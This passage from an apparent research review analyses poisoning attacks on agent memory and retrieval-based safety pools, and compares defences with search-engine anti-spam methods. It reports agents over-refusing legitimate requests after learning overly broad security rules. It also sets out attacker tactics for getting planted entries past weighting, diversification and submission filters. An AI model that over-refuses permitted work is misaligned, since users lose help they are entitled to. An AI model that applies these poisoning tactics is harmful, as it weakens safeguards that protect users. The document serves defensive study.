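A similar system for agents also became too strict. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that adds a security rule whenever a judge model flags an agent's behavior as harmful. Before each task, the retriever picks the three most relevant rules, with at most two from the same family, and adds the more general rules above them. On one set of tests, this reduced the success rate of prompt injections from 49.0% to 0.42%.

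In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang hid an instruction to add an outsider to a private channel in material that an agent read while working in Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent obeyed, and the defence learned to treat adding people in general as unsafe. The agent then completed only 18 of 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people, compared with all 50 without that episode in memory. None of 60 further injections succeeded, so a developer who tracked only attack success would have missed the problem.

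Noor and Jiang then tried Membrane's idea of supplying a harmless counterpart when the defence writes a rule. In a second batch of runs, this raised the success rate on legitimate requests from 52% to 82%. An automatic check that tried each new rule on eight invented harmless requests, and narrowed the rule if necessary, raised the rate to 88%. On another model, gpt-oss-120b, the counterpart did better than the check, with a success rate of 72% compared with 60%. The agent still refused some requests that the rule correctly allowed, because it applied the rule too cautiously.

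The attack works only on agents that follow the first injection, and three of the five models tested did not follow it. But the defence sometimes learned bad rules even when there was no attacker, for example after the judge mistook adding a colleague for an attack.

### Direct write access and lower weights

In their second poisoning test, Choi and colleagues gave the attacker direct write access to Membrane's memory, bypassing the models and checks that normally control what enters it. False refusals reached 32.1%, about twice the worst rate in the feedback test, while the attack success rate stayed near its level without poisoning.

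The planted cells had the same weight as genuine ones, 1.0. When the team reduced the weight of unvetted cells to 0.1, the retriever stopped returning the poison. The arithmetic is

score = weight × similarity

Suppose the five best vetted cells score between 0.60 and 0.75, and that only the top five reach the guard. An attacker has written a cell to match one particular request, and an honest user's report has produced another that matches it less closely. With invented similarities, the scores are:

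| New cell | Similarity | Score at weight 1.0 | Score at weight 0.7 | Score at weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.665 | 0.095 |
| Honest | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

A moderate reduction in weight can be worse than a severe one. At full weight, both the planted cell and the honest cell get in. At a weight of 0.1, neither does, and better wording can't help the attacker, because a cell would need a similarity of 0.60/0.1 = 6 to beat 0.60, and cosine similarity cannot exceed 1. At 0.7, the planted cell gets in and the honest one does not, because the attacker could adjust the planted cell's wording to match the request.

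Giving unvetted cells low weights works only when vetted cells compete for the same places. If a memory has fewer vetted cells than places, the retriever fills the rest with unvetted ones, whatever their weight. If every cell is unvetted, all their scores shrink by the same factor and their order stays the same.

### New cells need weight to be useful

This defence weights each entry by its provenance, the record of where it came from and who checked it, much as TrustRank scores a page by its links from approved sites. But Membrane gives cells that it writes from feedback the full weight of 1.0. The reduction to 0.1 therefore protects against someone who breaks into the memory, but not against the false reports that raised refusals to 15.4%.

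A developer could also give cells from live feedback a starting weight of 0.1, but that would probably remove most of the benefit of online learning. The score of 90.9 came from a memory whose new cells had full weight. Until somebody approved them, new cells at 0.1 would rarely outrank older ones, and the system would behave much like the frozen version, which scored 84.8. Choi and colleagues do not appear to have tested low weights together with online learning, so the best results for security and for adaptation come from different settings.

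Sunil and colleagues found a similar problem with trust scores for an agent's memories. A threshold that was too strict blocked every entry, and one that was too loose missed subtle attacks.

*SAFE-Mem* (2026), a memory system for assistants, bases an entry's authority on the channel it arrived through and on the user's own words. With GPT-5.6-terra, it stored the attacker's text in 38.0% of attacks but showed it to the model in only 1.1%, compared with 30.2% without a defence. Attackers who knew the design forged the account owner's signature, invented requests to remember the text and presented instructions as harmless background, but never raised an entry's authority.

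Unlike a personal assistant, a safety pool that learns from public reports has no single user who can say what to trust. The developer therefore has to decide which reports deserve full weight, and do so quickly enough to stop an attack that is already spreading.

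## Which search-engine defences carry over to pools of safety examples

Membrane could limit the effect of planted cells by giving unvetted cells a low weight, but genuine new cells would then have little effect too. Search companies have dealt with versions of this problem for decades, but only some of the assumptions behind their defences hold for a pool of safety examples.

| Defence | What it assumes | Does a safety pool meet the assumption? | Evidence |
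|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted seeds or provenance | Somebody can vet a core of entries, and trusted sources stay honest | Yes, if the pool records who wrote and checked each entry | Low weights kept planted cells out of Membrane's results, but spammers rented space on trusted websites |
| Independent endorsement | Endorsements are costly and come from separate people | Seldom, because similarity involves no endorsement | Silverfort added over 20,000 false downloads on ClawHub |
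| Duplicate detection | An attacker needs many similar entries | Partly, because one well-aimed entry may be enough | CorruptRAG worked with one text per question |
| Behaviour signals | Users react visibly to a bad result | For false refusals, but rarely for unsafe answers | False reports raised Membrane's refusals |
| Content classifiers | Bad entries look different from good ones | Poorly, because good entries include harmful requests and refusals | A perplexity filter barely affected PoisonedRAG |
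| Secret and changing ranking rules | Attackers can't work out what ranks highly | Partly, because attackers can send test requests | HotFlip passages for one retriever rarely worked on another |
| Later removal | The damage before removal is tolerable | For most false refusals, but not for a dangerous answer | J.C. Penney ranked at the top for months before Google acted |

Tracking provenance is the defence that carries over best. Search engines don't know who wrote most web pages, so TrustRank had to infer trust from links. A pool's developer controls how entries are added and can record who submitted each one, which model wrote the response and who checked it. A developer who finds one bad entry can then use the record to find and remove others from the same source. The record has to cover copies too, such as later A-MEM entries that describe an agent obeying a planted instruction.

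User behaviour is more useful for detecting wrongful refusals than for detecting forbidden help. A searcher who lands on spam is its victim and leaves quickly, which can signal a bad result. Similarly, a user whom a safeguard wrongly refuses may complain or try again, so a cluster of complaints can expose an example planted to cause refusals. But the person who gets forbidden help is usually the attacker, who has no reason to report it.

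A developer can also measure what an entry does before it goes live, which search companies mostly cannot do. The developer can add the entry to a copy of the pool, run a fixed set of requests through the safeguard and see which decisions change. Noor and Jiang automatically checked new security rules this way, using only eight harmless requests per rule. An attacker would aim at requests outside the test set, so the developer should write some of the tests specifically for each new entry.

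### Links and similarity

A link has to come from another site, but spammers could build those sites themselves as link farms, until TrustRank counted only trust that started from approved sites. An attacker with a copy of the embedding model can likewise compute similarity without anyone else's help.

Similarity scores have no equivalent fix, because each score depends on two texts and an attacker who wants forbidden help can write both. If the attacker copies the request they plan to make into the planted entry, and the retriever encodes requests and entries in the same way, the two texts have the same embedding and a cosine similarity of 1. This holds for any embedding model, so keeping the model private does not prevent the attack.

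It offers more protection when the attacker wants to affect other people's requests, for example to make an assistant refuse questions about child processes. This can be difficult even for an attacker who has the encoder. Li and Lupart's texts outranked at least one relevant document for 41.7% of the sampled queries on NQ, but for only 4.3% on Quora, a collection of short questions. The retriever was much more accurate on Quora, so the planted texts probably had to beat higher scores. Many stored requests in a safety pool are also short questions, which suggests that results from attacks on documents may overstate the danger. But the planted texts reached the top ten for 32% of the Quora queries, and an attacker can paraphrase a common question without optimising anything.

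### What authors do about a ranking rule

Competitive search is the study of how authors change their documents in response to rankings. *Competitive Search* (Kurland and Tennenholtz, 2022) treats these authors as players in a game whose rewards depend on the ranking rule. It focuses on legitimate rewriting and leaves out spam.

Search engines traditionally rank documents by how likely each is to be relevant, a rule called the probability ranking principle. Under mild conditions, this is the best rule for a fixed collection. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, proved that it can stop being the best once authors edit their documents to rank higher. Suppose a web page covers a popular subject and also has a section with information found nowhere else. If the page ranks low for the popular subject, its author may delete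 the unusual section so that the page matches that subject more closely. The ranking served the first searcher well, but anyone who later needs the deleted information can't find it.

Some randomness in the ranking left users better off overall in several of the cases analysed. A safety pool could similarly draw its four examples at random from the nearest 20, so that a planted entry would not be guaranteed selection. However, an attacker who can repeat the request could keep trying until the planted entry was drawn, and the safeguard would sometimes miss its best example.

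Another tempting change is to diversify the results, so that four near-copies can't fill all four places. A common method scores each remaining entry by

λ · relevance + (1 − λ) · difference from the entries already chosen

where λ sets the balance. Take λ = 0.5 and the child-process pool, after entry A has taken first place. Entry B has a relevance of 0.81 but, say, a difference from A of only 0.05, so it scores 0.43. A planted refusal with a relevance of 0.70 would have missed the top four on similarity alone. If its difference from A is 0.30, it scores 0.50 and comes second. Diversification stops a flood of copies, but it gives a single odd entry an advantage.

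In *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) analysed ranking rules that diversify search results, in a setting where document authors know both the embedding model and the ranking rule. The analysis found a trade-off between diversity and stability. In quite a few cases the collection may never settle, because some author can always gain by rewriting a document again.

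AI search can have the same problem. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models publishing as a game in which an author's reward is the share of citations their document earns, minus a penalty for moving away from what they originally wanted to publish. If the document closest to the answer gets all the credit, some of these games have no stable state. Games in which the system retrieves a few documents and then writes an answer may also never settle. The team proved that authors eventually stop changing their documents only for a fairly narrow family of rules for assigning credit, although in simulations they usually stopped under some other rules too. Stable rules did not always serve users better.

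Most of this theory concerns authors who want visitors. Honest contributors to a safety pool gain nothing when the retriever picks their entry, so they have little reason to rewrite it, unless the developer pays them by how often it appears. The theory is more useful for predicting attackers, who care about rank, but it gives developers no reason to expect attackers to settle on one kind of planted entry.

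### Secret and changing rules

An obvious response is to hide the ranking rule. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, worked out what authors should do when they see only the rankings. Documents can be treated as points on a line from 0 to 1, ordered for instance by how often they repeat the query. If the score rises to a single peak and falls away on both sides, and a document at 0.2 loses to one at 0.6, the peak must lie above 0.2, since otherwise the document at 0.2 would have won. Moving down the line therefore can't help the loser. Rewriting also takes effort, so going far past 0.6 probably isn't worthwhile. Raifer and colleagues proved that authors who want to minimise their worst-case regret will move towards the last winner, and that the winning author will leave the document unchanged.

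They then ran a contest in which 52 students competed on 31 queries over eight rounds for a bonus on their course grade. The students didn't know the rule but saw how the previous round's documents had ranked. Losing documents gradually became more like the winners. A classifier with no explicit knowledge of the rule could use these changes to predict whether a losing document would win the next round. Its accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 75.3% for always guessing that the document would lose again.

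Language models can also learn to write documents that rank highly. *RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to do this using only information about which version of a text had ranked highest and which lowest. The best model took first place in 60% of rounds against other models, compared with 20% by chance. Under three ranking rules it had not been trained on, it won only 27–29% of rounds. A model trained with a different retriever, Contriever, kept more of its advantage, winning 44–58% of rounds under unfamiliar rules. Changing the ranking rule clearly reduces an attacker's advantage, but a developer can't tell in advance by how much.

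Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval*, likewise report that a writing model is worse at promoting its document when the ranker uses a different language model. An unusual or private ranking model is therefore useful as a defence. AI search companies already benefit from some secrecy. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) describes their retrieval as hidden from publishers and changing from week to week, but the researchers observed it by replaying queries through a programming interface, so the secrecy is limited.

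The developer of a safeguard can hide more than a search engine can, because users never need to see the entries in the safety pool. The students could imitate the winning document because they knew which one it was, while a user of a safeguard sees only the model's response. An attacker can still learn from those responses by sending hundreds of slightly different requests and noting where refusals stop, unless the developer limits the rate of requests. A developer who publishes the pool, as Halloran did with RAG-Pref's examples, loses this advantage.

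### Entries that a model cannot skip

A searcher can skip a suspicious result, but a model processes every entry in the top-k, and one bad entry can be enough to change its answer. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, put one planted document among five and placed it closest to the question. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave the attacker's answer to 41% of the questions from NQ, 47% from TriviaQA and 68% from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

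Part of the trouble is that a model normally interprets each document in light of the ones before it. The team's defence, SDAG, stops the retrieved documents from influencing one another while the model processes them. With SDAG, the three rates fell to 17%, 20% and 41%. The defence needs access to the model's internals, so a developer who rents a model through an API can't use it. It also made answers less accurate when there was no attack, until the team briefly retrained the model.

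Nobody seems to have tried SDAG on demonstrations. It might weaken them, because four refusals in a row show a pattern that the model may miss if it processes each one separately.

The same experiments tested RAGDefender, a filter related to duplicate detection that relies on similarities among the retrieved documents. It reduced attack success on HotpotQA from 77% to 32% when two of the five retrieved documents were planted. With only one planted, the rate was 70%, slightly higher than the 68% without a filter. But when one of ten documents was planted, the filter cut the rate from 66% to 25%, so it can sometimes catch a lone planted document. In a safety pool, a filter like this might remove the wrong entries, because Safety Context Retrieval deliberately stores many examples of the same jailbreak, which look alike.

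Guard models also can't simply disregard what they retrieve. When She and colleagues gave them random Wikipedia paragraphs instead of relevant ones, verdicts still changed, although most of the models changed their verdicts on responses less often than they did with relevant paragraphs. Setting the models to reason harder and using a prompt that took the extra context into account each helped only marginally.

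Still, people and models differ only in degree. Searchers rarely look past the first few results, which makes spam profitable. Models also reject some of what they read, as Park and colleagues' agents did with claims they could check. A planted example of conduct, however, may contain no claim they can check.

### How much error is tolerable

Search engines remain useful even with a fair amount of spam. In Bevendorff and colleagues' product searches, 9% of the sites that Google returned most often were spam. A safeguard that let through 9% of dangerous requests would be inadequate, mainly because attackers can try again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and 63% after a hundred.

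This argument applies much more to unsafe compliance than to false refusals. Someone who can't get an answer to a programming question about child processes will be annoyed and look elsewhere, as a searcher does after a useless result. A developer could reasonably accept a few planted refusals and remove them when users complain. The pool may also be only one of several safeguards. If a separate filter checks the model's answers, a bad entry does harm only when the filter also misses the resulting failure. A developer who relies on the pool alone has no second check, and this was nearly the case for the DeepSeek models in Halloran's tests.

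### A small pool that people have read

The best answer to these difficulties is that a safety pool doesn't have to be open like the web. Castillo and Davison distinguish the "open Web", where a search engine can't take quality for granted, from a "closed Web" of a few carefully maintained collections that it can fully trust. Information retrieval began with closed collections, such as library catalogues, and a developer can build a safety pool the same way. It then doesn't matter that attackers can compute similarity, because they can't add entries, and the model can safely read the whole pool as long as every entry is good.

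These pools are small enough for a person to read in full. At two minutes per entry, one person could read Membrane's maximum of 200 cells in a day. Class-RAG's 7,050 entries would take 235 hours, or about six working weeks, and the 50,000 in Safety Context Retrieval would take about 1,670 hours, most of a working year. No search company could do this for the web. For a pool that changes slowly, I think the reply is right, and a developer who doesn't need outside submissions should not accept any.

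Closing the pool has limits, though. Reviewers miss things, and a planted refusal is much harder to spot than the error message left in Class-RAG's library. A closed pool also doesn't stop users from looking for wording that retrieves no relevant refusal. Most importantly, developers chose pools so they could react quickly, and many new attacks first come to light in reports from outside.

### Screening 1,000 submissions a day

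Suppose a pool accepts submissions from the public and receives 1,000 a day, of which 1% are malicious. An automatic filter stops 99% of the malicious ones. Eight is a useful number to watch for, because in the tests of Safety Context Retrieval, 8 to 16 examples of one attack were enough to take nearly all four places. The expected wait is

days = entries needed / (malicious submissions per day × share that get through) = 8 / (10 × 0.01) = 80

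If the submissions are independent, the chance that eight get through in the first 30 days is about 1%. Deleting every unchecked entry after 30 days would then keep the average number of planted entries at three.

If the filter also wrongly rejects 1% of the 990 honest submissions, it discards about ten of them a day, as many as the malicious ones it catches, so half of the rejected submissions would be genuine.

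An attacker who knows about the filter doesn't have to accept any of these numbers:

| What the attacker does | Malicious submissions per day | Share that get through | Entries needed | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 10 | 1% | 8 | 80 days |
| Opens more accounts | 100 | 1% | 8 | 8 days |
| Tests drafts on a copy of the filter | 10 | 50% | 8 | 1.6 days |
| Targets one known request | 10 | 1% | 3 | 30 days |
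| Does all three | 100 | 50% | 3 | About 1.5 hours |

The attacker chooses the 1%, limited only by the price of accounts. The 99% applies to the attacks used to test the filter, but an attacker can keep rewriting a draft until it passes. For a known request, three entries are enough because they would outnumber the one genuine example left in the top four.

The assumption of independence also fails, which may be the most damaging change. Once the attacker finds one wording that passes, close variants will probably pass too, so eight entries could get in on the same afternoon. A limit on similar entries, like Membrane's, or a limit per account would slow this down, but neither would restore the 80 days. ClawHub's experience also suggests that determined attackers can get more accounts or addresses.

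Reading every submission would defeat most of these tactics, but at two minutes each, 1,000 submissions a day would take 33 hours to read, which is full-time work for at least four people. If the attacker adds thousands more, the queue grows and honest reports wait longer.

### Checked entries and fast reactions

A developer can estimate how many extra attacks succeed while new examples wait for review. ReNeLLM succeeded 20.3% of the time against fixed refusals and 9.7% of the time once Safety Context Retrieval had examples of it in the pool. If a new jailbreak behaved like ReNeLLM and people used it 500 times a day, each day of review would allow about 53 extra successes, or 371 a week. Membrane also did worse against new attacks when its memory was frozen.

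Those successes have to be weighed against the harm a planted entry could do, which depends on the type of entry. A refusal example added in a hurry mostly risks blocking legitimate requests, and the developer can withdraw it when people complain. If the example shows the model complying, the risk is a dangerous answer that nobody reports. It therefore makes sense to admit new refusals quickly and to hold any example that would make the model more permissive until a person has read it. The refusals still need a test on similar harmless requests, or an attacker could use the fast route to make the model refuse a whole topic.

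A developer could also reserve places in the prompt. Of the four examples, three would always come from the checked part of the pool, and one could be a recent unchecked entry that expires after, say, two weeks. New entries would then have a real chance of reaching the model, which a low weight would not give them. An attacker could fill only one of the four places, however many accounts they opened and however closely the planted text matched the request, whereas full weight would set no such limit. RobustRAG's vote works best with this kind of cap, although its guarantee would still need the three checked examples to agree.

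No one appears to have tested this arrangement on a safety pool. One weakness is that planted entries and honest reports would compete for the same place. An attacker who wanted to keep a jailbreak working could flood that place with harmless-looking refusals on the same subject, keeping the genuine warning out until somebody had time to check it.
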